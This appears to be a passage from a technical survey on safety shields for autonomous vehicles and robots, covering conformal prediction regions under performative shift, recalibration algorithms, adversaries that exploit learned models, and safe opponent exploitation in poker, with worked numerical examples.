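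Without such conditions, a stable point can be a bad one. If a car stops for anyone near the kerb, regular users of a crossing learn to step out without looking. Forecasts are then poor, the region covers the road, and the shield has to stop the car for everyone. If the car never slows down, they learn to wait, so a small region is accurate and the car can keep its speed. The 95% region is valid in both cases, but the first car hardly moves and the second gets its coverage by intimidating people. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves an extreme version of this, in which a predictor can be calibrated in a strong sense to the outcomes it produces and still have the highest possible expected loss on them.

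### Recalibrating after every change

Binny and Dixit turn the circle into an algorithm for a vehicle that plans around prediction regions. Each round has four steps:

1. Drive with the current radius $r_j$ and record a set of interactions.
2. Apply the rank rule to the forecast errors to get a new radius $q_j$.
3. Move part of the way towards it, with $r_{j+1} = (1-\gamma)\,r_j + \gamma\, q_j$.
4. Stop if the radius has hardly changed, and otherwise repeat.

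Their proof of convergence treats a round as a map from one distribution of interactions to the next. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance by which one would have to move the paths in one distribution to obtain the other. The first assumption is that the calibrated radius changes by at most $L_{CP}$ times the distance between two distributions. The second is that the distribution moves by at most $L_{MPC}$ for each metre of change in the radius. If

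$$L_{CP} \cdot L_{MPC} < 1,$$

every round brings any two distributions closer together, and Banach's fixed-point theorem ensures that the rounds converge to a single stable distribution. In the example above, the radius gets five times closer to its final value in each round.

The coverage guarantee applies only to this final distribution, not to the earlier rounds. The condition also allows only one stable point, so the theorem doesn't apply to the crossing with two, where a cautious car and an aggressive car can each confirm its own forecast.

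Binny and Dixit argue that $L_{CP}$ is at most 1 under mild assumptions, but a quantile can be far more sensitive than that. Suppose 95% of pedestrians end up 0.2 m from their forecast position and 5% sprint 4 m away from it, so the 95% radius is 0.2 m. If one more person in a thousand starts to sprint, the average path moves by less than 4 mm but the radius jumps to 4 m, so $L_{CP}$ is about 1,000. The jump disappears if errors of every size between 0.2 m and 4 m are reasonably common, so the bound depends on how errors are spread around the chosen quantile.

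Besides smoothing the updates, the partial step with $\gamma$ can make the radius converge when full steps would diverge. Suppose that near the stable point, each extra metre of radius lowers the required radius by 1.2 m. Full steps then overshoot, so a deviation of 10 cm becomes 12 cm on the other side, then about 14 cm back on the first side. With $\gamma = 0.8$, each round multiplies the deviation by $0.2 - 0.8 \times 1.2 = -0.76$, so the radius converges. Partial steps can't help if each extra metre of radius raises the required radius by more than a metre, because the radius then drifts away from the stable point in one direction.

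### Two and three vehicles

Binny and Dixit tested the method on simulated vehicles that start on a circle and have to reach a point roughly opposite. In the first test, one of two vehicles used prediction regions and the other avoided it with an ordinary planner. In the second, all three vehicles used regions, so they all changed their behaviour between rounds. The allowed miss rate for the regions was 15% with two vehicles and 10% with three. The one-time calibration used 1,000 interactions, and the iterative methods used 250 in each of four rounds. A run counted as a success if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 s and no vehicles collided.

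| Method | Two vehicles: misses / collisions / successes | Three vehicles: misses / collisions / successes |
|---|---|---|
| No region | – / 43.0% / 57.0% | – / 35.2% / 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 0.3% / 0.0% / 90.5% | 40.4% / 2.3% / 88.5% |
| Recalibrated each round | 12.4% / 0.5% / 96.5% | 11.0% / 1.0% / 87.5% |
| Recalibrated and predictor retrained | 4.1% / 1.5% / 97.0% | 7.1% / 0.0% / 97.0% |

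The results for one-time calibration show that the direction of the shift is hard to guess. With two vehicles, the regions were far too large, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three vehicles, the same procedure gave regions that missed four times as often as allowed, though few misses led to a collision.

The paper reports an improvement in success rates of up to 9.6%, which appears to be the relative gain from 88.5% to 97.0% with three vehicles, or 8.5 percentage points. Recalibration without retraining did not produce this gain, as it gave a success rate of 87.5%. With two vehicles, recalibration alone raised the success rate from 90.5% to 96.5%. So when several agents adapt at once, it seems important to update the forecasts as well as the margin around them.

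The rounds before convergence were often dangerous. The algorithm starts with a radius of zero, and 42.5% of the first runs with two vehicles ended in a collision. After the first calibration, the vehicle had no collisions and almost no misses. The next round used a smaller radius, and there were misses in 16.6% of cases and collisions in 6.5% of runs. These collisions are acceptable in a simulator but not on a street, where a designer would have to start from a large radius.

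When Binny and Dixit continued past the stopping point with three vehicles and no retraining, the radii began to change again. They conclude that the fixed point is unstable. They also tried several values of $\gamma$ and found that the radii swung more with larger steps, as overshooting would produce. Coverage and success rate were better in the second round than in the fourth, so the result depended partly on when they stopped.

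### When the planner changes sides

Binny and Dixit justify the second assumption, about $L_{MPC}$, for planners whose solution varies smoothly with the radius, "without abrupt switching". Planners that steer around people switch abruptly. Suppose a delivery robot 1 m wide wants to pass a woman standing in a corridor. She has 2 m of free space on her left and 3 m on her right, and passing on her left is quicker. The robot and the radius fit on her left only if the radius is at most 1 m, so the robot passes on her left at 1.00 m and on her right at 1.01 m. If she steps half a metre away from whichever side it takes, a 1 cm change in the radius changes where she ends up by 1 m. That is a ratio of 100, and it grows without limit as the change in radius gets smaller.

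The algorithm then cannot converge, because planning with any radius leads to behavior that requires a different one. Suppose the predictor expects her to step to her left, as she does when the robot passes on her right. The required radius is 0.8 m when the robot passes on her right and 1.2 m when it passes on her left. A robot that plans with 0.8 m passes on her left and measures 1.2 m. When it plans with 1.2 m, it passes on her right and measures 0.8 m, so the radius alternates between the two values forever.

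Small steps can hide this. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the first round moves the radius from 0.8 m to 0.88 m. This change of 0.08 m is below the stopping threshold of 0.1 that Binny and Dixit used with two vehicles, so the algorithm can stop while the robot keeps passing on the left with a radius that is 0.32 m too small. Their paper gives two versions of the stopping test. The version in the text compares successive smoothed radii and would stop here. The version in the algorithm listing compares the newly measured radius with the one in use (1.2 m with 0.8 m) and would continue, so it is clearly the one to use.

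A robot can be safe here without a fixed point. If it keeps a radius of 1.2 m, it always passes on the right, where 0.8 m would be enough. Coverage only requires $Q(r) \le r$, so a designer who values safety over efficiency can look for any radius that satisfies this inequality.

The smoothness assumption is also easier to defend for many different encounters than for one. Suppose the radius at which the robot changes sides varies evenly over a range of 2 m from corridor to corridor. Increasing the radius by 2 cm then changes the robot's side in 1% of encounters. The person in each of those encounters moves by 1 m, so the average path moves by 1 cm, and the ratio is 0.5 instead of 100. Binny and Dixit need smoothness only on average over encounters, and a varied set of streets may well provide it.

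### Keeping coverage at every update

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues aim for coverage in every round, including the early ones, by bounding how far people can respond to a policy change and adding that bound to the measured radius.

In their setting, a policy $\pi$ is a sequence of planned inputs, such as the car's velocity at each step. Let $y_t(\pi)$ be the pedestrian's position at time $t$ when the car follows $\pi$. They assume a constant $\beta$ such that

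$$\max_t \|y_t(\pi') - y_t(\pi)\| \;\le\; \beta\, \|\pi' - \pi\|,$$

where $\|\pi'-\pi\|$ is the largest change in the input at any step. The comparison is between the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, under two policies.

Each walk's score is its largest forecast error. If every position moves by at most some distance, the score changes by at most that distance. So if a radius $q_j$ is valid for the current policy $\pi_j$, then $q_j + \beta\|\pi_{j+1} - \pi_j\|$ is valid for a new policy $\pi_{j+1}$.

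This creates a smaller circle, because the new policy depends on the new radius. One solution is to try different radii, plan with each, and search for the smallest one that passes the test. The other solution uses a second constant $L_U$, which bounds how much the plan changes for each metre of radius. The product $\kappa = \beta L_U$ then bounds how many metres of extra forecast error can result from changing the radius by one metre. The new radius has to satisfy

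$$r_{j+1} \;\ge\; q_j + \kappa\, |r_{j+1} - r_j|.$$

For $\kappa < 1$, the smallest solution is

$$r_{j+1} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{q_j + \kappa r_j}{1+\kappa} & \text{if } q_j \le r_j, \\[3mm] \dfrac{q_j - \kappa r_j}{1-\kappa} & \text{if } q_j > r_j. \end{cases}$$

Suppose the car has planned with a radius of 2.0 m, the new recordings give $q = 0.8$ m, and $\kappa = 0.25$. The radius can shrink, so the first formula applies:

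$$r_{j+1} = \frac{0.8 + 0.25 \times 2.0}{1.25} = 1.04 \text{ m}.$$

The radius has changed by 0.96 m, which can add at most $0.25 \times 0.96 = 0.24$ m to the errors. The new radius covers this increase, since $0.8 + 0.24 = 1.04$ m. If a designer adopted 0.8 m instead, the radius would change by 1.2 m and the errors could grow by $0.25 \times 1.2 = 0.3$ m. The required radius could then be as large as 1.1 m, leaving the region up to 0.3 m too small. If the next recordings, made with a radius of 1.04 m, give $q = 0.9$ m, the radius shrinks again to 0.93 m.

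The second formula can give a radius larger than the measured radius. If the recordings had given 2.3 m instead of 0.8 m, the new radius would be $(2.3 - 0.5)/0.75 = 2.4$ m. Enlarging the region also changes the car's policy, and people might respond to the more cautious car differently from what was predicted.

### A pedestrian and five quadcopters

In the first study by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, a simulated pedestrian walks at a steady pace but also moves away from the car, faster as the car gets closer. The predictor omits this reaction by design. Each round uses 1,000 runs of 50 steps, and the target is 90% coverage of the pedestrian's whole path.

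With the robust update, the radius shrank from its large starting value to about 0.78, the car took a shorter route, and coverage stayed at the target. When the update used each measured radius without the extra term, coverage fell to almost zero in the early rounds and recovered only when the radius settled. Two versions that never updated the measured radius ended with a radius of about 0.54, and their coverage also fell to almost zero.

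Coverage probably collapsed so completely because the simulated pedestrians are so alike. Random variation shifts each of them by only about 0.11 in each direction over a whole run. When the car comes closer, it pushes all of them away by a similar amount, so a region that is slightly too small misses nearly everyone. Real pedestrians differ more, so the same mistake would probably reduce coverage less on a real street, but a recalibration that looks harmless can still destroy a region's coverage.

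In the second study, a quadcopter flew among five others in a simulator. The radius started at 8 m, fell to 3.82 m after one update and reached about 1 m after five. The quadcopter's reward for progress towards its goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68, and coverage stayed above 90%.

This study doesn't test the protection against reactions, because every method in it avoided collisions, including the ones that ignored the shift. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had trained together to avoid collisions and hardly changed their flight when the first one changed its own. The radii are consistent with this. Working backwards from the first update gives a measured radius of 1.31 m when the quadcopter planned with 8 m, and the final value was about 1 m. The required radius changed by about 0.3 m while the radius in use changed by 7 m, a ratio of roughly 0.04, compared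 with the $\kappa$ of 0.6 that the study assumed. The study does show that the method can start with a very cautious radius and remove most of it within a few rounds.

### How well can anyone know the response?

The robust update depends on $\beta$. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive a formula for it from the sensitivity of each party's motion at a single step, and they acknowledge that the result grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the pedestrian in their simulation, the formula gives a $\beta$ of about 190 if we take the units as metres and seconds and assume that she and the car never come closer than 0.8 m. By this bound, changing the car's speed by 1 m/s could move her by 190 m within 5 s. But the simulated push never exceeds 1 m/s, so the real effect can't be more than 10 m. If the two can come arbitrarily close, there is no finite bound, because the direction of the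 push flips when the car moves from one side of her to the other.

They therefore suggest estimating the constants from data. The designer runs the system with a range of radii and takes the steepest change between any two of them. Under some conditions on the sampling, this gives a valid upper bound with a stated confidence. This is easy in a simulator, but on a real street the designer would have to drive with small radii to find out how people respond, before knowing whether those radii are safe. The designer also can't see the same person with the same intentions meet two different cars, so has to compare groups of people.

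People's decisions may not have a finite $\beta$ in any case. Suppose a pedestrian crosses if the car is more than 3 s away. A car 24 m from her at 8.1 m/s will arrive in 2.96 s, so she waits. At 7.9 m/s it will arrive in 3.04 s, so she crosses, and 2 s later she is 3 m from where she would otherwise be standing. A speed difference smaller than this 0.2 m/s, but across the same threshold, would have moved her just as far. Averaging over encounters was enough to preserve Binny and Dixit's assumption, but it doesn't preserve this one, because the bound has to hold for every path.

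A weaker requirement would be enough for coverage. The radius depends only on the 90% or 95% quantile of the errors, so the designer only needs to know how fast this quantile can change with the policy. If pedestrians differ in how large a gap they accept, the quantile may change gradually even though each person's decision is abrupt. The designer would still have to get this rate of change from data or from a model of how people cross roads.

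The second premise, that the initial radius is safe, is easier to satisfy because the worst-case radius is safe for every policy. That radius may leave the car no way past the pedestrian, but the car can start with a plan that ends in a stop.

The third premise is more restrictive. The plans are open-loop, meaning the car fixes all its inputs at the start and carries them out whatever the pedestrian does. Each round then repeats the same scenario with the same forecast. In the quadcopter study, a filter corrects the inputs at every step, but it avoids the original forecast positions, not the observed ones. A shield updates its observations every half second and acts on them, so the car's inputs and the pedestrian's movements affect each other within a single encounter. The theorem doesn't cover this, but every shield in the previous sections works this way.

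The confidence level also applies to each round separately. If each round has a 5% chance of an unlucky calibration set, the chance that 20 independent rounds all avoid one is only 36%. Allowing a 0.25% chance per round keeps the total chance over 20 rounds below 5%. With 1,000 runs, this only requires lowering the miss rate used for calibration from 6.1% to 4.5%.

### Does the radius settle?

The coverage proof holds for any $\kappa$ below 1, but Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove convergence only for $\kappa$ below 1/3. Their bound multiplies the distance from the final radius by $2\kappa/(1-\kappa)$ in each round. At $\kappa = 0.6$, the value in the quadcopter study, this factor is 3. The radius shrank steadily in that study, even though the bound allows the distance to triple each round.

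The reason is that the bound treats every round as if the radius were growing, which is the worse of the two formulas. Let $r^*$ be the final radius, and suppose the measurements are exact. If the current radius is above $r^*$, the measured one is smaller than it, and the first formula applies. The new radius then stays at or above $r^*$, and its distance from $r^*$ is at most

$$\frac{2\kappa}{1+\kappa}$$

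times the old one. This factor is below 1 whenever $\kappa$ is, and at 0.6 it is 0.75. If the current radius is below $r^*$, a single use of the second formula takes it to $r^*$ or above, and from there it shrinks. So without sampling error, the radius converges for every $\kappa$ below 1, and the limit of 1/3 belongs to the proof more than to the method.

With sampling error, a large $\kappa$ may still keep the region from ever becoming quite steady, though the region stays conservative. Near the final radius, chance will sometimes make the measured radius larger than the current one. At $\kappa = 0.6$, an excess of 10 cm then enlarges the radius by 25 cm.

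### One radius for five opponents

In the quadcopter study, the designers computed a separate radius for each of the five opponents and used the largest for all five. They intended this to keep all the opponents inside their regions at once, but if each region has 90% coverage and no two opponents are ever outside at the same time, all five stay inside only 50% of the time.

The correction for an unlucky calibration set may explain why the measured coverage was still above 90%, since it happened to leave enough margin for all five opponents together. With 200 runs and a 5% chance of an unlucky set, the correction lowers the allowed miss rate from 10% to 1.3%, so each radius is the 198th smallest of 200 errors. Averaged over calibration sets, such a radius covers one opponent with a probability of 198/201, and the union bound then gives at least 92.5% for all five.

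With 2,000 runs, the correction would lower the miss rate only to 7.3%, and the union bound would guarantee joint coverage of only about 64% for the five. More data would lower the joint coverage. As with several pedestrians in one scene, the remedy is to use one score per run, taken over all opponents.

### Regions that depend on the car

A designer can make the region depend on what the car does, instead of correcting it after each change of policy. *SPARC* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a pedestrian's next move depends only on the present states of the car and the pedestrian. A neural network predicts the pedestrian's movement over the next 0.1 s from the recorded states of both, and calibration sets a box around the prediction. A filter then keeps the car away from the box.

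If people respond only to the current situation, a new policy changes which situations come up but not how people respond to them. That removes much of the distribution shift, since the forecast already accounts for a fast car. It also means that people don't react to the car's past behavior, so a pedestrian who saw the car yield a minute ago behaves like one who didn't.

But the situations that come up still matter for calibration. Wang and colleagues collected their data with simulated cars driving at a constant speed and then deployed a car that slows down for the pedestrian, so the calibration data include no car that brakes at the last moment. If people are harder to predict in front of such a car, the box is too small just when the filter intervenes. The designer could record new data with the filtered car, but the resulting box would change how the car drives, and the designer would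 then need to record data again.

In their test, the pedestrian's speed was very random, and the car could brake but not steer:

| Controller | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| No filter | 11.20% |
| Filter around the predicted position, no box | 10.80% |
| Filter with box, 50% misses allowed | 4.21% |
| Filter with box, 25% misses allowed | 1.96% |
| Filter with box, 15% misses allowed | 1.62% |

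Avoiding only the predicted position barely reduced collisions, so nearly all of the improvement came from the box. Wang and colleagues divide each collision rate by the unfiltered car's 11.20% and compare the result with the allowed miss rate. For the last row this gives 14.46%, just under 15%, which they present as confirmation of their guarantee. But the guarantee limits the probability of an unsafe state, not this ratio, and the row's collision rate of 1.62% is far below 15%. The close match between 14.46% and 15% seems to be a coincidence.

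Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, go further and make the region depend on the robot's plan. They run the whole circle in simulation before every move:

1. Forecast everyone's path and plan as if the forecast were exact.
2. Simulate many crowds that react to this plan, with random destinations.
3. Measure how wrong the forecasts are in these crowds and set the radii from the errors.
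4. Plan again with the new radii, with a penalty for departing from the last plan.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the plan and the radii settle or a limit is reached, then carry out the first few actions.

Real pedestrians do not have to encounter a badly calibrated robot while the radii converge. Huang and colleagues see this as the main advantage over adaptive updates, which need long real-world interaction before their long-run guarantee becomes meaningful. They report that the robot balanced speed and consideration for others well in simulated crowds of different sizes, and that computation was fast enough for practical use.

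The guarantee, however, applies to simulated people who follow a standard collision-avoidance algorithm called ORCA, in which each agent chooses a velocity that avoids everyone else. Someone looking at a phone doesn't do that, and a robot that calibrates on attentive people will get regions too small for inattentive ones. Huang and colleagues also pool the errors of all simulated people over overlapping stretches of time and treat them as exchangeable, although errors from one person tend to be similar.

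The loop has another gap, because the robot carries out the last plan with radii that come from crowds reacting to the second-to-last one. The difference is negligible if the plans have converged, but Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees convergence. A robot whose plans alternate between passing left and passing right would stop at the iteration limit with radii for the wrong side. The penalty for changing the plan makes this less likely, but it can also keep the robot on a plan whose radii are out of date. Enlarging the final radii by the bound on people's response would close the gap in principle. The designer can estimate that bound safely in a simulator, though the difference between simulated and real people would remain.

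### Finding out what caused a shift

When misses become more frequent after an update, the designer needs to know whether the new policy caused them, because going back to the old policy should help in that case but won't if the cause was the weather.

Recordings from before and after the update can't show whether pedestrians are reacting to it, because other conditions may have changed at the same time. A fleet operator can instead have each car choose at random between the old radius and the new one before every encounter. A smaller radius will miss more people even if the forecasts are as accurate as before, so the operator should compare forecast errors rather than misses. If the errors are larger with the new radius than with the old one on the same days and at the same crossings, people are reacting to the change. If the errors have grown equally with both, something else caused the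 increase.

This works for immediate reactions but can fail for slow ones. People who use a crossing every day meet cars with both policies and can't tell them apart, so experience with the bolder cars also changes how they act in front of the cautious ones. The errors grow under both policies, and the shift appears to have an outside cause even though the new policy caused it. To detect it, the operator would have to assign whole neighbourhoods to one policy or the other for months, reducing the sample from thousands of encounters to a handful of neighbourhoods.

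## When a rival exploits the learned model

A rival gains from the shield's errors. A racing driver may want the other car to give way, a thief may want a delivery robot to stop in an empty street, and a vandal may simply want a crash. The pedestrians in the previous section cause errors only as a side effect of reacting to the car, and they don't want it to hit them.

When people merely reacted, recalibration settled on a radius of 1.42 m. But if the car keeps meeting one rival who knows the current radius and always moves just outside it, only the worst-case radius holds. Each new radius is slightly too small until it reaches 4 m, the furthest the rival can move in 2 s.

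### Why a clean record is not enough

The argument against statistical bounds on a rival has four premises:

1. He can physically take an action outside the learned set.
2. From some state that the relaxed shield permits, this action leads to a failure that the agent can no longer prevent.
3. He will at some point face the agent in such a state.
4. He will then prefer this action to good behaviour.

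If all four are true, the failure happens, however well he behaved before. A record of past behaviour can't rule it out. Suppose one person at the kerb always stays below 0.45 m/s, and another does the same for months until one day, when the car is 12 m away and keeps its speed, he runs into the road. Their records are identical up to that moment, so any method that fits the opponent action set to the record gives both people the same set. If that set includes the run, the shield is not relaxed in that state; if it doesn't, the second person can cause a collision.

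Conformal prediction avoids this problem by assuming exchangeability. When the other agent is a rival, that assumption depends on the rival's intentions, and the rival can violate it at any time by changing its behavior.

A defence has to make at least one premise false:

| Premise | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| He can act outside the learned set | A physical limit, such as a barrier or a speed limiter |
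| The action causes a failure | A worst-case shield that checks every action, or a relaxation that risks only tolerable failures |
| He meets the agent in such a state | A limit on how often the agent enters these states |
| He prefers the harmful action | Penalties, or the danger to himself |

More recordings don't help, and a lower miss rate helps only if it enlarges the set of predicted actions to include the harmful one. Traffic is not a zero-sum game, so the danger to themselves deters most people from running in front of cars. It deters a rival much less if he is steering a remote-controlled vehicle. *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini) studies how far to trust a prediction in games that are not zero-sum.

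### Five misses that matter

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the permitted miss rate after every forecast, and its long-run guarantee holds even against an adversary. The guarantee limits how often the adversary can make the forecast miss, but the adversary can still choose when those misses happen.

Suppose the target miss rate is 5%, the learning rate is 0.05, and the car checks a one-step forecast every half second. The predictor forecasts that the rival will stand still, and he does for 95 steps, or 47.5 s. Each correct forecast raises the permitted miss rate by 0.25 percentage points, so it climbs from 5% to 28.75%. Then he moves for five steps, and the forecast misses each time. Each miss lowers the permitted rate by 4.75 points, which brings it back to exactly 5%. He can repeat this cycle forever, with 95% coverage each time.

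Setting the radius from recent errors doesn't protect the car either. With a window of 30 errors, the radius stays close to zero for the first four moving steps, because small errors still fill all the ranks that the rule uses. To cause a fifth miss, the rival only has to move faster than he did at the second miss. In the kerb example he needs 1.25 s to reach the strip of road, so three of the five misses are enough.

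Accidental misses often happen when the car is far away or the person is walking away from the road, but this rival saves all his misses for when the car is 12 m away. A minimum radius doesn't stop him, since he can move further than that. If the designer counts whole encounters instead of steps, he can behave as predicted in nineteen encounters and run in the twentieth.

### Manipulating the belief

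The shield in *Deception Game* assigns a probability to each type of opponent and ignores types with a probability below 20%. A rival can mislead it by acting in ways that keep the probabilities spread across several types or that make the wrong type look most likely.

In the earlier example, the shield predicts speeds around 0 m/s for a pedestrian and around 4 m/s for a Segway rider. A rider who alternates between 1 and 3 m/s moves the estimated probability that they are a pedestrian back and forth between 50% and 73%. The probabilities of both types stay above the threshold, so the car has to guard against a fast move in one direction and a slower one in the other. The car loses time and room, but the shield becomes more cautious, and the car stays safe if the solution of the game is exact.

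Hu and colleagues trained an opponent that behaves like this. In their eighteen-variable version, the car was unsure of the person's type and which of nine places the person was heading for. They used reinforcement learning to train the car and the opponent against each other, and the simulator replaced any opponent action outside the assumed set with one inside it. In one run, the opponent alternated between pedestrian and Segway movements for the first 4.4 s. The car then deliberately steered left, and the opponent's response revealed that it was a pedestrian. Because a pedestrian can't reverse direction quickly, the car turned right and passed in front.

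The table shows how often runs ended in failure against four opponents, with 1,000 runs each:

| Opponent | Guards only against the most probable type | Belief-space shield | Worst-case policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary limited to the assumed set | 40.7% | 5.7% | 22.3% |
| The same adversary without the limit | 62.5% | 36.4% | 8.1% |
| Adversary trained without regard to beliefs | 5.2% | 1.0% | 7.4% |
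| Person walking to a goal with random deviations | 10.3% | 0.5% | 5.2% |

The belief-space shield rarely failed against an ordinary walker or a purely physical attacker. Most of the danger came from the adversary that could leave the assumed set, and the 36.4% figure may well understate that danger, because the adversary trained with the limit on and never practised the moves that the limit ruled out. Against the worst-case policy, it even did worse with more freedom, which would not happen if it used that freedom well.

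The game doesn't account for these moves because it treats a false identity as real. When a Segway rider stands still to look like a pedestrian, the solver drops his type and computes the rest of the game as if he can no longer move fast, so the deception looks like a mistake. Solving the game over beliefs therefore covers an opponent who hides among the types still on the list, or who brings a dropped type back through actions the shield still treats as possible, but it can't cover one who uses an action that the shield has already excluded or that no listed type could take.

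In his 2026 follow-up, Hu reports that the adversary learned to keep the car's belief close to even. He found that 94.3% of runs were safe with the belief-space shield and 77.7% with a filter that ignores beliefs. These figures exactly match the 2023 failure rates of 5.7% and 22.3%, so they appear to come from the same experiment and shouldn't count as a replication.

A rival can also deceive a robot for longer by choosing the movements that reveal the truth most slowly. Bansal and colleagues show how to calculate how long a robot may need to correct a wrong belief about a person. Someone who isn't trying to deceive the robot might reveal the truth sooner.

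### The price of exploiting a model

Game theorists have studied a similar trade-off in games such as poker, where an agent can win more by relying on a model of its opponent but can lose if the model is wrong. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a Nash equilibrium strategy guarantees an average payoff of at least the "value of the game", whatever the opponent does. A strategy's exploitability is how far below that value a perfect opponent could push its average payoff.

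In rock-paper-scissors with one point per win, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, and the value is zero. Suppose a model says that the opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter each. Paper is then the best reply, but an agent that always plays paper loses every round to an opponent who switches to scissors. These are some of the options:

| Rock / paper / scissors | Average payoff if the model is right | Worst-case payoff |
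|---|---|---|
| 33% / 33% / 33% | 0 | 0 |
| 33% / 43% / 23% | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| 33% / 67% / 0% | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| 0% / 100% / 0% | 0.25 | −1 |

The third option earns two thirds of the possible gain for one third of the possible loss. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) gives a method for computing such compromises in very large games. The method changes the game so that the opponent must follow the model with probability $p$ and may otherwise do anything. The agent's equilibrium strategy in this modified game is called a restricted Nash response. In the example, it is the equal mix for $p$ below 2/3, the third option for $p$ between 2/3 and 8/9, and always paper above that.

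They prove that no other strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model. Let $v$ be the value of the original game and $\varepsilon$ the exploitability of the restricted Nash response. The free part of the opponent exploits this response as much as possible, so the response earns

$$p \cdot (\text{payoff against the model}) + (1-p)(v-\varepsilon).$$

Any other strategy with exploitability of at most $\varepsilon$ gets at least $v-\varepsilon$ from the free part. If it also earned more against the model than the response does, it would earn more in the modified game, so the response would not be an equilibrium strategy.

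Johanson and colleagues tested the method on two-player Texas Hold'em poker. For each of several programs, they built an approximate best response and a restricted Nash response. They chose $p$ so that the restricted Nash response's exploitability was about 100. The table gives winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. On this scale, a player who always folds loses 750.

| Target program | Best response: against target / average over eight programs | Restricted response: against target / average over eight programs |
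|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 / −129 | 85 / 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 / −14 | 234 / 57 |
| A60 | 2,170 / −142 | 582 / 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 / −148 | 293 / 46 |

The best responses beat their targets but lost on average across opponents, even with the target included. The restricted responses won on average, though a program close to equilibrium averaged 56 without modelling its opponents.

*Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* is closer to a relaxed shield, since it keeps a set of strategies that contains the opponent's true one with high probability. The method was tried on a robot that returns table-tennis serves. However, a set learned from earlier rounds may not contain the opponent's current strategy if the opponent has changed strategies since then.

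Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, make the loss limit independent of the model. Their agent builds a restricted response from the deviations it has confirmed so far. Before playing this response, the agent calculates the most any opponent could win against it and discards the response if that amount exceeds a fixed budget. This limits the expected loss per hand even against an opponent who knows the strategy. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies the same kind of limit to exploratory moves, which an agent makes only to learn about its opponent.

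In a small poker game, Li and Huang compared their agent with one that used the same estimates but mixed equilibrium play with a full best response. The mixture had an exploitability of 2.04, about fourteen times the budget, compared with 0.15 for their agent. Against one opponent with many small weaknesses, the restricted response with $p = 0.5$ captured 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. In a larger game, short matches often gave too little evidence to confirm any weakness, so the agent missed opportunities to exploit its opponents.

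### Why earlier winnings cannot pay for a collision

Ganzfried and Sandholm's *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015) lets an agent take risks without its expected payoff falling below the value of the game. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) explains that their algorithms keep a running total of the "gifts" an opponent has given by playing badly. The agent can then risk up to that total.

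Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because the equal mix averages zero whatever the opponent does, and a lucky win doesn't count. Suppose the opponent has a fourth move that always loses him a point, and he uses it once. The agent can then risk that point by playing paper for certain in one round or by using the 33/67/0 mix in three rounds. In the worst case, either choice brings its expected total back to zero.

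This works because gains and losses add up. A shield has to satisfy a different kind of condition:

$$\underbrace{\sum_t \text{payoff}_t \;\ge\; 0}_{\text{card game}} \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \underbrace{\min_t\, g(x_t) \;\ge\; 0}_{\text{shield}}$$

Here $g$ is again the margin to failure. A large margin earlier doesn't raise the minimum if a collision happens later. In the simpler simulations of *Deception Game*, relaxing the shield saved about 1.5 s per encounter, which would add up to about 26 minutes over a thousand encounters, but no amount of time saved makes up for hitting someone.

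The rival could also fill such an account while losing little himself. In a zero-sum card game, he loses as much as the agent gains from each gift, but at the kerb he can wait politely a thousand times, lose almost nothing, and then use up the car's whole allowance in one encounter.

Limits on total loss have the same difficulty. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) shows that in some zero-sum games an agent can exploit weak opponents while risking only a constant total loss, however many rounds it plays. This is an excellent guarantee for card games, but if each collision counts as one unit of loss, it guarantees no collisions only when the constant is below one.

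Shields can use the same order of steps as Li and Huang. The learned model proposes an action, and a separate check then considers every reply the opponent could make.

### What the defences cost

The safest way to apply that check is to keep a worst-case shield underneath that can block any action. The relaxation then adds no actions to those the worst-case shield allows. The learned model can only help the car choose among them, for example by predicting that someone is likely to cross so that the car slows down early. In the larger simulations of *Deception Game*, the worst-case policy failed or ran out of time in 84% of runs against the unrestricted adversary. A rival who only wants to delay the car is therefore better off if the car has a worst-case shield.

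Hu suggests a less demanding arrangement, in which the robot switches to a conservative filter only when its inference about the opponent seems unreliable. The switch can come too late against a rival who behaves predictably until he attacks. The inference looks reliable until then, and by that time the car may have left the worst-case winning region. For instance, at 9 m from the pedestrian's level, the conservative shield has no safe action left.

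Another option is to relax the shield only where the car can recover from a mistake. If every collision counts as a failure, this is the same rule as the veto, because the worst-case winning region is the set of states from which the car can recover however other agents behave. The rule becomes more permissive if the designer separates serious failures from tolerable ones, using worst-case assumptions for the serious failures and learned bounds for the rest.

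Suppose that only contact above 4 m/s is serious. At 12 m, the car can keep its speed for half a second and then brake, and the rival can't bring about contact at more than 3.8 m/s. At 9 m, braking at once limits the contact speed to 2.1 m/s, but waiting half a second would allow contact at about 5 m/s. The allowed actions are as follows:

| Distance | Worst case, no contact | Worst case, no contact above 4 m/s | Relaxed, no contact |
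|---|---|---|---|
| 24 m | keep speed, brake | keep speed, brake | keep speed, brake |
| 12 m | brake | keep speed, brake | keep speed, brake |
| 9 m | none | brake | keep speed, brake |

A shield that applies both the third and the fourth column gains an action at 12 m and still has one at 9 m. If the two conflict, the limit on serious contact has to take priority. The combined shield recovers part of the relaxation, but only by accepting that a rival can cause contact at up to 4 m/s, which might be tolerable for two padded warehouse robots but would be hard to defend for a car and a person.

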